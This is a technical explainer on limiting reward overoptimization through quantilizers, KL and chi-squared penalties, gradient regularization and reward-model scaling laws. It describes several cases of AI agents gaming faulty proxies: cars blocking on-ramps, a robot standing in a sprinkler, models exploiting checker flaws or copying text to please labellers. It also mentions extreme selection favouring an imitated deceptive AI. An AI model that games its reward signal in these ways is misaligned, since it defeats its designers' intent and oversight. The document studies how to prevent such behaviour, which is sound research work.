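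The accuracy of the estimate depends on the ratings and the sample. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a million actions and each disaster does 10,000 units of harm, disasters add 0.01 to *k*, but a test set of a few thousand answers will almost certainly miss them. A designer can also fit the density-ratio cap to measured violations without estimating *k*, but this has its own data requirements.

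### When to imitate or maximize instead

Carey asks which policy has the best guarantee when the designer knows less about the proxy's errors. In his *robust reward problem*, the true reward of an action is its proxy reward plus an unknown implicit reward, which may be positive or negative. The agent has demonstrations from the base policy, and the designer knows only that their average implicit reward is at least −*k*. This assumes that the demonstrations adequately show anything the teacher leaves out of the instructions. The agent looks for the policy that does best under the worst implicit reward within this bound.

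The answer depends on how large the implicit reward of a single action can be:

| Possible implicit reward | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of any size, gains of at most *g* | Quantilizer | *U*(*q*) − (*k* + (1 − *q*)*g*)/*q* |
| Losses of at most ℓ, gains of any size | Maximizer or imitator, whichever guarantees more | Highest proxy reward − ℓ, or average proxy reward of the base policy − *k* |
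| Losses and gains of any size | Imitator | Average proxy reward of the base policy − *k* |

With *g* = 0, the first row is Taylor's guarantee. Even small hidden gains weaken it considerably. In the example with evenly spread scores and *k* = 0.005, allowing gains of up to 0.1 reduces the guarantee at *q* = 0.1 from 0.90 to zero. The best *q* rises to 0.46, which guarantees 0.64. If gains are unlimited and losses can't exceed 0.2, maximizing the proxy guarantees 0.80, more than any quantilizer. If losses can instead reach 0.6, maximizing guarantees only 0.40, and the agent should imitate.

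In the last row, any departure from imitating the base policy makes some action more common and another less common. The adversary can assign a very large loss to the first and an offsetting gain to the second, which leaves the base policy's average unchanged but gives the agent a very large expected loss.

If the designer can rule out hidden gains and knows that losses can't exceed ℓ, a maximizer guarantees 1 − ℓ in the same example. The quantilizer guarantees 0.90, so its guarantee is better whenever ℓ is above 0.1.

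Hidden gains are a problem because, in Carey's *k*, gains on some actions cancel losses on others. A designer who can examine actions individually can avoid this by averaging only the overestimates, as in the definition of *h* above. Taylor's guarantee then holds even if other actions have hidden gains.

Imitation might still be better. Suppose a clinic's scheduling system learns from experienced nurses, and its proxy is the number of patients seen per hour. Occasionally a nurse spends an extra twenty minutes with a patient and catches a serious illness. A quantilizer that keeps the fastest tenth of schedules would drop most of those visits. Its guarantee would still hold, but the nurses' own schedules might do more good than the quantilizer is guaranteed to do.

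### Many decisions in a row

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Part of the reason is that density ratios multiply across steps. For example, if a harm requires three particular moves in a row and the base policy makes each with probability 1%, the harm happens once in a million attempts. An agent that applies *q* = 0.1 separately at each step can raise this to one in a thousand. An agent that draws complete three-step plans from the base policy, picks one at random from the top 10% and carries it out can raise it only to one in 100,000.

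Making *q* larger at each step would also control the total cap, but the agent would get a lower proxy score than if it selected among complete plans. For a total cap of 10 over ten decisions, each step could have a cap of only 1.26, or *q* = 0.79. If each step's proxy score is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent then collects about 6.0 over the ten steps, compared with 5.0 for imitation and about 6.6 for selecting from the top 10% of complete ten-step plans, which has the same total cap.

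Quantilizing each decision separately is safe when each decision has its own hidden cost that doesn't depend on the other decisions. Each of *T* decisions then has an expected cost of at most *k*/*q*, so the expected total is at most *Tk*/*q*. An assistant that answers unrelated questions from different people might come close to meeting this condition, but an agent that spends a week on one software project does not.

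The quantilizing agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* selects a state only once. It moves at random until it has visited every state, picks a random state from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, goes there and stays. If the agent can stay in any state, its average loss compared with the best policy gets close to zero when only a small fraction of the states are corrupt.

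Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, works with a more general setting, the finite Markov decision process. This is an environment with a finite number of states, where the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Hidden costs belong to states and add up over time. Let *Z*_π(*s*) be the share of time that policy π spends in state *s*, with later steps counting for less, and let *Z*₀(*s*) be the base policy's share. The *quantilal* policy maximizes

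$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim Z_\pi}[R(s)]-k\,\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_0(s)}$$

(Kosoy writes η for *k*.) The fraction is a density ratio for states, and *k* times its maximum is the worst hidden cost the agent could incur. If the base policy spends 1% of its time at a loading bay and the new policy spends 20% there, the ratio is 20, and with *k* = 0.005 the agent must allow for a hidden cost of 0.1. The designer supplies *k* but doesn't have to choose *q*, because the calculation finds the best cap together with the policy.

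Kosoy computes the policy with a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the guaranteed value and the share of time the agent spends on each action in each state. The shares must add up to one, and the time spent in each state must match how often the agent arrives there. The agent can spend no time in states that the base policy never visits. For each remaining state, the guaranteed value can't exceed what the agent would earn if all the hidden cost lay in that state. The solution is exact, and the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

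This is practical for a small simulated warehouse. The program needs a list of every state, the probability of every transition and the base policy's share of time in each state, which no one could provide for an agent that browses the web.

### Bad settings and bad proxies

A designer who sees only proxy scores will notice a *q* that is too large more easily than one that is too small. At *q* = 0.5 on the grid, the agent keeps so many empty tiles that its average true reward is only 0.24, and its average proxy reward is also mediocre, at 0.26. At *q* = 0.01, the proxy score was perfect even though the result was disastrous.

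Sometimes no quantile works well. If empty tiles replace the goal tiles, imitation (*q* = 1) earns 0.099, and every smaller *q* does worse because the only way to score highly is to visit the corrupt tile. A designer who knows that *k* is 0.01 would see this in advance, because *G*(*q*) is then best at *q* = 1. MIRI mentions another difficult case, in which ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

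An agent could instead choose at random among all actions whose scores are within some margin of the highest. This avoids mediocre actions, but the margin can include only harmful ones. The density-ratio cap also depends on how many ordinary actions fall within the margin. On the grid, a margin of 0.1 includes the goal tiles, but a margin of 0.05 includes only the corrupt tile.

Changing the task may be easier. The designer of a warehouse robot can ask for one crate, give no extra reward for further crates, and clear a path to the crate beforehand. Many ordinary plans then earn the full reward, so the robot can use a large *q* and still fetch the crate.

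### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty proxies. A car between two hills had to reach a finish line quickly, but its proxy rewarded being far to the right. A one-legged hopping robot had to stay up and move forward, but its proxy rewarded leaning forward at the ankle. In the game Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary score. The true reward subtracted a penalty for time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, where it could collect points indefinitely.

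Human players supplied 901 demonstration runs for the car, 3,835 for the hopper and 380 for pinball. For each quantilizer, Carey kept the top fraction *q* of the runs, ranked by proxy score, and trained a neural network to copy them. He compared these quantilizers with a network trained on all the runs and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy. The methods section gives quantile sizes between 0.125 and 0.5, but the results caption lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs of each.

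In all three tasks, the reinforcement learner scored well on the proxy but badly on the true reward, where the quantilizers beat it. In the hopper task, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 substantially outperformed imitation, but larger quantile sizes gave little improvement. In the car and pinball tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is true for the reinforcement learner but only partly true for imitation.

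Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's theorem, because its implicit reward could never be positive. Carey points out that the theorem applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas these networks only approximated one from a sample of demonstrations. The small sample was probably a serious limitation at small *q*. The top 1% is about 38 runs for hopper but about four for pinball, which is very little data for learning a video game. The number of recorded demonstrations therefore sets a practical lower limit on *q*, whatever the value of *k*.

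### Quantilizers and generative models

LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Best-of-*n* sampling from a language model trained on human writing is an easy way to approximate one, but it is not obvious that the selection adds much, since a developer could instead ask the model how an unusually capable and careful person would do the task.

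If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, selecting the top 1% of its answers could solve it reliably, provided the proxy scores solutions above other answers. If it solves the problem once in a trillion attempts, *q* would have to be about one in a trillion, and the limit on hidden cost would become a trillion times *k*. Such extreme selection might also favour answers in which the model stops imitating a human expert and instead imitates, for example, a deceptive AI posing as one, if that produces more impressive answers.

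Defenders of quantilization can reply that it is meant to be safer than a maximizer, and that nobody proposed it as a way to make a generative model safer. It is useful when the model's ordinary answers are safe and the task requires only moderate selection. A developer can also avoid having to draw many samples indefinitely by training a second model on the selected answers. The more serious risk may be that the model's ordinary answers are unsafe. Asking the model to answer as a careful expert doesn't remove that risk, and neither does any choice of *q*, since even at *q* = 1 the agent incurs the base policy's hidden cost, *k*.

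## Choosing the KL coefficient when training language models

Developers who train language models with a KL penalty usually choose β by experiment, using a judge they trust more than the proxy. The judge may be a group of people, a larger reward model or a language model with grading instructions. The judge's accuracy limits how well developers can choose β.

### Train, judge and adjust

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories and summarize text. They trained the reward model on human comparisons and rescaled its output so that the base policy's answers had a mean reward of 0 and a variance of 1. At β = 0.1, which they used for news summaries, each nat of divergence lowers the penalized reward by a tenth of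 a standard deviation. They used β = 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

A developer can roughly estimate a starting value of β from the standard deviation σ of the base policy's rewards. If those rewards follow a normal distribution, the KL-penalized optimum diverges from the base policy by σ²/(2β²) nats, so a developer who wants a divergence of *D* nats would start at β = σ/√(2*D*). With σ = 1, this gives β = 0.22 for 10 nats and 0.1 for 50 nats. Real rewards may not follow a normal distribution that far from the mean, and training may stop before it reaches the optimum, so the developer still has to measure the actual divergence.

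The developer then trains the model, saving checkpoints, and has the judge compare each checkpoint's answers with the base policy's. If the proxy score keeps rising while the judge's ratings fall, the developer raises β or goes back to an earlier checkpoint. If the ratings are still rising when training ends, a smaller β or a longer run may do better.

Any weakness in the judge affects the choice of β. In the Reddit task, human labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but the model copied whole sentences from the posts 71% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A developer who tuned β on those ratings would have been partly choosing how much the model should copy.

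### Steering β towards a target

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target *D*:

$$e_t=\text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t-D}{D},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

The error *e* is the difference between the current divergence and the target, divided by the target and clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the target is 10 nats. If the divergence is 11 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats, clipping reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one update. At that rate, β takes about 35 updates to double.

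The targets were 10 nats for happy story continuations and 6 nats for vividly descriptive ones. The controller doesn't help choose these targets, so the developer has to choose *D* instead of β.

A target can also be riskier than a fixed coefficient. Under a fixed β, training stops moving the model away from the reference model once another nat of KL divergence would add less than β to the reward. A controller with a KL target keeps lowering β until the model reaches the target, even if the only remaining way to increase the reward is to exploit an error in how it is measured. This is why a budget of 5 nats was much more dangerous than a fixed β of 0.2 in the earlier example of a one-in-a-million disaster.

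Sometimes the controller fails in the other direction. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) tested the controller with an initial β of 0.05, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model in small steps. Midway through training, the reward began to drop because the model had moved so far from the base policy that the penalty outweighed the reward.

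### Where the true reward peaks

Measuring overoptimization takes so many ratings that collecting them from people would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the GPT-3 models' answers.

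The gold score first rose and then fell as the model moved away from the base policy. With *d* = √KL as the measure of distance, and the base policy's average gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods. Roughly, *a* describes how much the proxy helps at first, and *b* how quickly its errors outweigh that benefit. Gao and colleagues call these constants α and β, but their β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.

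For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where it equals *a*²/(4*b*). With illustrative values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, and the score there is 1.

| Samples (*n*) | KL (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

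With these constants, drawing 22,000 samples improves the gold score about as much as drawing six. A developer could find the peak without going past it, because dividing the gold score by *d* gives *a* − *bd*, which is linear in *d*, so measurements at a few small values of *n* are enough to estimate both constants. Gao and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the shape of the curve up to *n* = 60,000.

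These are averages over many prompts, and the scores for a single prompt can be erratic. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. A developer who judged checkpoints on a handful of prompts could easily pick the wrong one.

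For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = *e*^(*a*/*b* − 1), so its position depends heavily on the constants. With *a* = 1, the peak is at 20 nats if *b* = 0.4 and at 35 nats if *b* = 0.36. But the curve is quite flat near the top. If the peak were at 20 nats, a developer who went to 35 would lose about 5% of the gold score, and one who went to 80 would lose 38%.

Gao and colleagues found that *b* was smaller for larger proxy reward models, while in reinforcement learning *a* stayed about the same. A better reward model therefore allows a larger KL budget, and a budget tuned for an old reward model may be too small for a new one. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little.

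The size of the language model mattered less, since models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. The larger model gained less from the optimization. Two sizes are too few to establish a rule. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* to get the same improvement, so a KL budget that works for one method shouldn't be used for the other.

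Developers can move the peak to a greater distance by collecting new comparisons during training and retraining the reward model. If they do this *k* times at equal intervals of distance, and the constants stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning adds *bd* ln *k* to the gold score. The best distance and the highest score are then both *k* times as large. Gao and colleagues expect this to hold only up to some number of rounds.

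Later experiments found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reinforcement learning formula fitted win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It derived a new law for proxies trained on limited preference data that explained 97% to 99% of the variation in its results.

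### Penalty or early stopping

Gao and colleagues used a KL penalty in only one of their reinforcement learning experiments. In that experiment, they varied the penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from the base policy. A larger penalty made the model settle closer to the base policy, but its gold score there was no higher than an unpenalized model's at the same distance. Stopping the unpenalized run early would have given the same result.

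The penalty did raise the *proxy* score at a given distance. Most developers see only that score, so a penalized model could look better to them than an unpenalized one even if it is no better.

Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to their training settings. Even without an explicit KL penalty, PPO slows the model's drift from the base policy because it discourages large changes from a recent version of the model. The penalty might matter more with an algorithm that limits changes less.

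The penalty also has uses mostly unrelated to finding the peak. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it to keep stories coherent and on topic, since their labellers judged only the style. Without the penalty, the model produced strings of unrelated words that the reward model scored highly. They also describe it as a way to keep the model's answers varied.

An accident in the same project shows that fluent text can still be harmful. A coding error trained the model to produce the lowest-rated continuations, while the KL penalty continued to push it towards natural language. Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced only readable, sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

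### Finding the best sampling setting

Tuning a method that selects among finished answers takes much less compute, because the developer can try every setting on the same set of answers. Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm, HedgeTune, for tuning best-of-*n* and their own Best-of-Poisson method, which draws a random number of samples.

HedgeTune needs a collection of answers with both proxy and gold scores. It replaces each proxy score with its rank *u*, from 0 for the worst answer to 1 for the best. If *r*(*u*) is the average gold score of answers at rank *u*, the best *n* satisfies

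$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

The left side is proportional to how much a small increase in *n* changes the average gold score. The increase makes answers above rank *e*^(−1/*n*) more likely and answers below it less likely. At the best *n*, the gain from the first group offsets the loss from the second. The algorithm solves the equation numerically and rounds *n* to a whole number.

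In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, the gold score is proportional to *u*¹²(1 − *u*), where *u* is an answer's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The gold score peaks at *u* = 0.92 and falls to zero at *u* = 1. The average gold score under best-of-*n* is proportional to *n*/((*n* + 12)(*n* + 13)), which is highest at *n* = √156, or about 12.5. If gold scores are scaled so that the maximum is 1, best-of-12 averages 0.68, compared with 0.19 for a single sample and 0.03 for best-of-1,000.

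They also prove that the average gold score has at most one turning point as *n* increases, provided gold scores are bounded and never negative. This makes the equation easy to solve. However, the turning point may be a minimum, so a developer should check that the gold score falls on both sides of it. There may also be no turning point, because more selection always helps or always hurts.

The main difficulty is obtaining the gold scores. In the paper's most realistic experiment, a gold reward model scored 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 12.6 million answers in total, which is more than people could rate. The paper suggests using a language-model judge or an expensive reward model for the calibration, which the developer does once. A developer who has only preference data can try several settings instead.

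The proxies in this experiment had 44 million parameters and learned from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. HedgeTune found a setting near the peak in cases where the gold score rose and then fell. When the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best choice was the unchanged base policy.

Another experiment used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and a proxy made deliberately wrong about the highest-scoring ones. It also tested soft best-of-*n*, which draws *n* answers and picks one at random, favouring those with higher proxy scores. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5%, soft best-of-*n* with a tuned setting did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-*n* once *n* reached about 50.

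Because Best-of-Poisson closely imitates the KL-penalized optimum, its best setting can also suggest a β for training. This β is only a starting point, because actual training may not reach that optimum. After two million training examples, Ziegler and colleagues still found a significant gap between their model's reward and the highest reward possible at the same KL divergence.

### When a program can check the answers

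For tasks such as mathematics, a program can often compare the model's final answer with the correct one. Developers call rewards based on such checks *verifiable rewards*, and they have largely stopped relying on the KL penalty when using them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, set β to 0.04 for its DeepSeekMath model in 2024 and to 0.001 for its reasoning model R1 in 2025. The teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models then dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). The penalty slows training and may not improve the result.

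Even the larger of these coefficients would give little protection against a flaw in the checking program. If the program gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to all others, β = 0.04 allows the trained model to make an answer up to *e*²⁵, or about 72 billion, times as likely as it was under the base policy. Suppose a trick that exploits the flaw has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base policy, and no other answer earns the reward. At the optimum, the model uses the trick 98.6% of the time. Reducing β to 0.001 or zero therefore removes very little protection against such flaws. In practice, the penalty at such values affects how quickly and steadily the model changes during training.

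Removing the KL penalty leaves the developer dependent on the checker that scores the answers. Ackermann and colleagues note that rule-based rewards often include points for the right format, which a model may learn to earn at the expense of correct answers. If the checker is a language model, unusual formatting can cause it to accept a wrong answer.

Their replacement is *gradient regularization*. It penalizes the model when a small change in its parameters would change the average proxy reward a lot:

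$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

*J* is the average proxy reward, φ stands for the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that true quality usually changes gradually between similar answers, so a narrow peak in the proxy reward, where similar answers score much lower, is probably an error. The penalty steers training towards broader peaks without requiring the model to stay near the base policy.

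In their experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty whether the rewards came from learned reward models, rules or language-model judges. In one run, a small model learned school mathematics from a slightly larger judge that could see the correct answers, and the gradient became much larger just as the true reward collapsed. A developer could watch for this increase without any gold scores, although one run is not enough to show how reliable the warning is.

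The method's theory assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete words. The theory also doesn't cover proxies that are wrong over a broad region. The developer has to choose γ as well, and so still needs a better judge.

### Reference resets and schedules

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace its base policy with the current model. This *reference reset* lets the model keep improving when the penalty would otherwise prevent further change.

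If each round of training reached its optimum, the first round would multiply the base policy's probabilities by *e*^(*R*/β) and rescale them. The second round would do the same to the resulting policy, making the combined factor *e*^(2*R*/β). After *m* rounds with the same reward, the policy would be the same as after a single round with a coefficient of β/*m*.

On the grid from the earlier examples, an agent with β = 0.15 goes to the corrupt tile 17% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.72. After a second round it goes there 30% of the time, and after a fifth round 76% of the time, with its true reward down to 0.22. A developer could get the same sequence of policies by keeping the original base policy and lowering β to 0.075, then 0.05, and so on. The current value of β would then show how conservative the agent still is. With resets, β stays at 0.15 and the measured divergence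 returns to zero each time, so the developer can't see the total change unless they also measure divergence from the original model.

Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless found that resets improved results on a summarization task. Training rarely reaches the optimum, so the path it takes can affect the result. They found that resets led training to broader peaks, where the reward model was more accurate, and interpret resets as an indirect form of gradient regularization.

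### The smallest coefficient tested

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reports a direct test of β in creative writing, using values of 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. The test used online direct preference optimization (online DPO), in which the model repeatedly writes two stories for a prompt and learns from a judge's choice between them. The β in the training formula sets how strongly the base policy restrains the model.

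A separate gold judge with 32 billion parameters compared the resulting stories, and the researchers calculated Elo ratings, as used in chess, from its choices. The smallest coefficient did best, with a peak of 1122 at β = 0.002 compared with 357 at β = 0.1. On the usual Elo scale, that gap would mean winning about 99% of comparisons. Ratings did not rise with every reduction in β, as 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

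This is some evidence that developers have been setting β too high, but it comes from a single kind of task and training method. The best value may be even smaller than 0.002, since the experiment doesn't show where the gold rating would start to fall. The researchers smoothed their KL measurements before saving them, so they do not claim to have found a safe limit on divergence.

The proxy's accuracy on a test set may be an unreliable basis for choosing β. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal test error are equally robust to optimization. But when Raychev and colleagues compared judges saved at different stages of training, one that agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time trained a better writer than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. A judge can become more accurate on human-written stories without becoming more accurate on the stories a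 model writes as it learns to score higher with that judge.

The same problem may affect the gold judge, which learned from Reddit votes on human-written stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. In one experiment at the default β of 0.02, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint with the highest gold rating began with the same line.

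## Deriving the penalty from how well the proxy tracks the true reward

A designer who knows how closely the proxy follows the true reward during ordinary behaviour can calculate a penalty's coefficient instead of finding it by experiment. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a theorem that gives this coefficient for a penalty based on chi-squared divergence.

People tend to choose proxies that track the true objective under normal behaviour. In one traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars regulate the flow among human drivers, and the true objective is short commutes. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But an agent that maximizes average speed makes its cars block the on-ramps. The highway then moves freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this,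 so the correlation between speed and commute time in their driving didn't reveal the problem.

### The theorem

Let *z*(*a*) be the proxy reward of an action and *y*(*a*) its true reward, each measured in standard deviations above the base policy's average. Their correlation under the base policy is *r*, which must be positive. For any policy π that takes only actions the base policy sometimes takes,

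$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[y]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[z]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from the base policy.

To prove this, define *e* = *z* − *ry*, the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Under the base policy, *e* has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − *r*². Under π, its average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(\rho-1)\,e]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(\rho-1)^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]}=\sqrt{\chi^2(1-r^2)}$$

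where ρ is the density ratio and the middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since *z* = *ry* + *e*, the proxy gain is *r* times the true gain plus at most this amount, and rearranging gives the theorem.

The designer can't observe the left side of the theorem but can maximize the right side. In the proxy's own units, this means maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

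where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The coefficient is therefore σ√(1 − *r*²). (Laidlaw and colleagues call it λ, but it is unrelated to the impact weight.) It multiplies the square root of the divergence, so a designer can't use the same number in a penalty on chi-squared itself.

A worse proxy lowers the maximum guaranteed gain, even though the formula divides by *r*. The guaranteed gain is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − *r*²))/*r*, and this factor falls as *r* falls, from 0.5 at *r* = 0.8 to 0.27 at *r* = 0.5.

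### A one-step example

Suppose the base policy's proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that σ = 0.289, and *r* = 0.8. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.2 averages 0.9 on the proxy, compared with 0.5 for the base policy, a gain of 1.39 standard deviations. The quantilizer's chi-squared divergence is 1/*q* − 1 = 4, so the penalty is √(0.36 × 4) = 1.2. The guaranteed true gain is (1.39 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.23 standard deviations.

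| Quantile size | Proxy gain | Penalty | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.36 | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The best quantile size is 0.36, and below 0.14 the agent might do worse than the base policy. If *r* is 0.5 or less, no quantilizer has a positive guarantee here.

Quantilizers are the best policies when the designer knows only the average hidden cost. When the designer knows the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, weighting each action by how far its score exceeds a cutoff works better. In this example, the best such policy discards the bottom 47% of actions and guarantees a gain of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the best quantilizer.

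On the grid from the earlier examples, *r* is 0.91 and σ is 0.24, which gives a coefficient of 0.099. The resulting agent goes to the corrupt tile 13% of the time and to a goal tile 87% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.79, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.62. The designer needs only the base policy's behaviour to calculate the coefficient, but has to know the true rewards of that behaviour. If a sample happened to miss the corrupt tile, *r* would be 1 and there would be no penalty.

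The designer can use a learned reward model's error to bound *r*. If the model's mean squared error under the base policy is at most ε times the true reward's variance, *r* is at least 1 − ε.

### Why similar actions are not enough

When an agent takes many steps, the theorem compares *occupancy measures* instead of action probabilities. A policy's occupancy measure is its share of time in each state, as in Kosoy's calculation, divided further by the action it takes there:

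$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t\,\Pr(\text{state } s \text{ and action } a \text{ at step } t)$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one.

Suppose a machine is never repaired once it breaks. Under the base policy it has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, and a new policy raises this to 2%. With γ = 0.99, the share of time the machine is working falls from 50% to 34%. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies' shares of time is 0.11, but the average divergence between their action probabilities is only about 0.003. As the risk of breaking shrinks and γ gets closer to 1, the average action divergence approaches zero while the divergence between shares of time hardly changes.

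Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For any *r* below 1, there is an environment where some policy raises the penalized proxy reward and lowers the true reward. This holds for KL, chi-squared and many other divergences, however the designer scales them.

They also found the problem in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that was only slightly more likely than the base policy to give a little less insulin left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

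For a language model that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of divergence are equal, because the model's choice of answer doesn't affect which prompts it receives. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

Occupancy measures are harder to calculate than action probabilities. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) trains a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's. It uses this network's output to estimate the density ratio and lowers the reward wherever the ratio is high. ORPO alternates between training the agent and training the second network.

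### Experiments in five environments

Besides traffic and glucose, Laidlaw and colleagues tested a pandemic simulator, a language model, and a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns. The tomato proxy rewarded the robot for watering tomatoes but also for standing in a sprinkler, which made all the tomatoes appear watered. For the language model, a large reward model supplied the "true" reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but maximizing the proxy without a penalty led to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved.

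The table shows median true rewards over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
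| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty helped most in the glucose simulator, where it achieved most of the possible gain while penalties on action probabilities failed to improve on the base policy. In the pandemic simulator, even the better penalties produced an agent that did far worse than one trained on the true reward. Chi-squared penalties on occupancy did not always beat KL penalties on occupancy. A KL penalty on states alone did best in the pandemic simulator, at −10.24, but its results in the traffic simulator varied enormously between runs.

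However, these figures are for the best coefficient of each penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward, and a deployer doesn't have the true reward. They tried multiples of σ from 1 down to 0.01, and down to 0.0001 for the language model, instead of calculating the multiple the theorem gives. The theorem would give a multiple of 0.01 only if *r* were 0.99995. The experiments therefore support the form of the penalty more than the formula for its size. They also suggest mistakes in the coefficient matter less with this penalty, since chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked well over a wider range of coefficients than penalties on actions.

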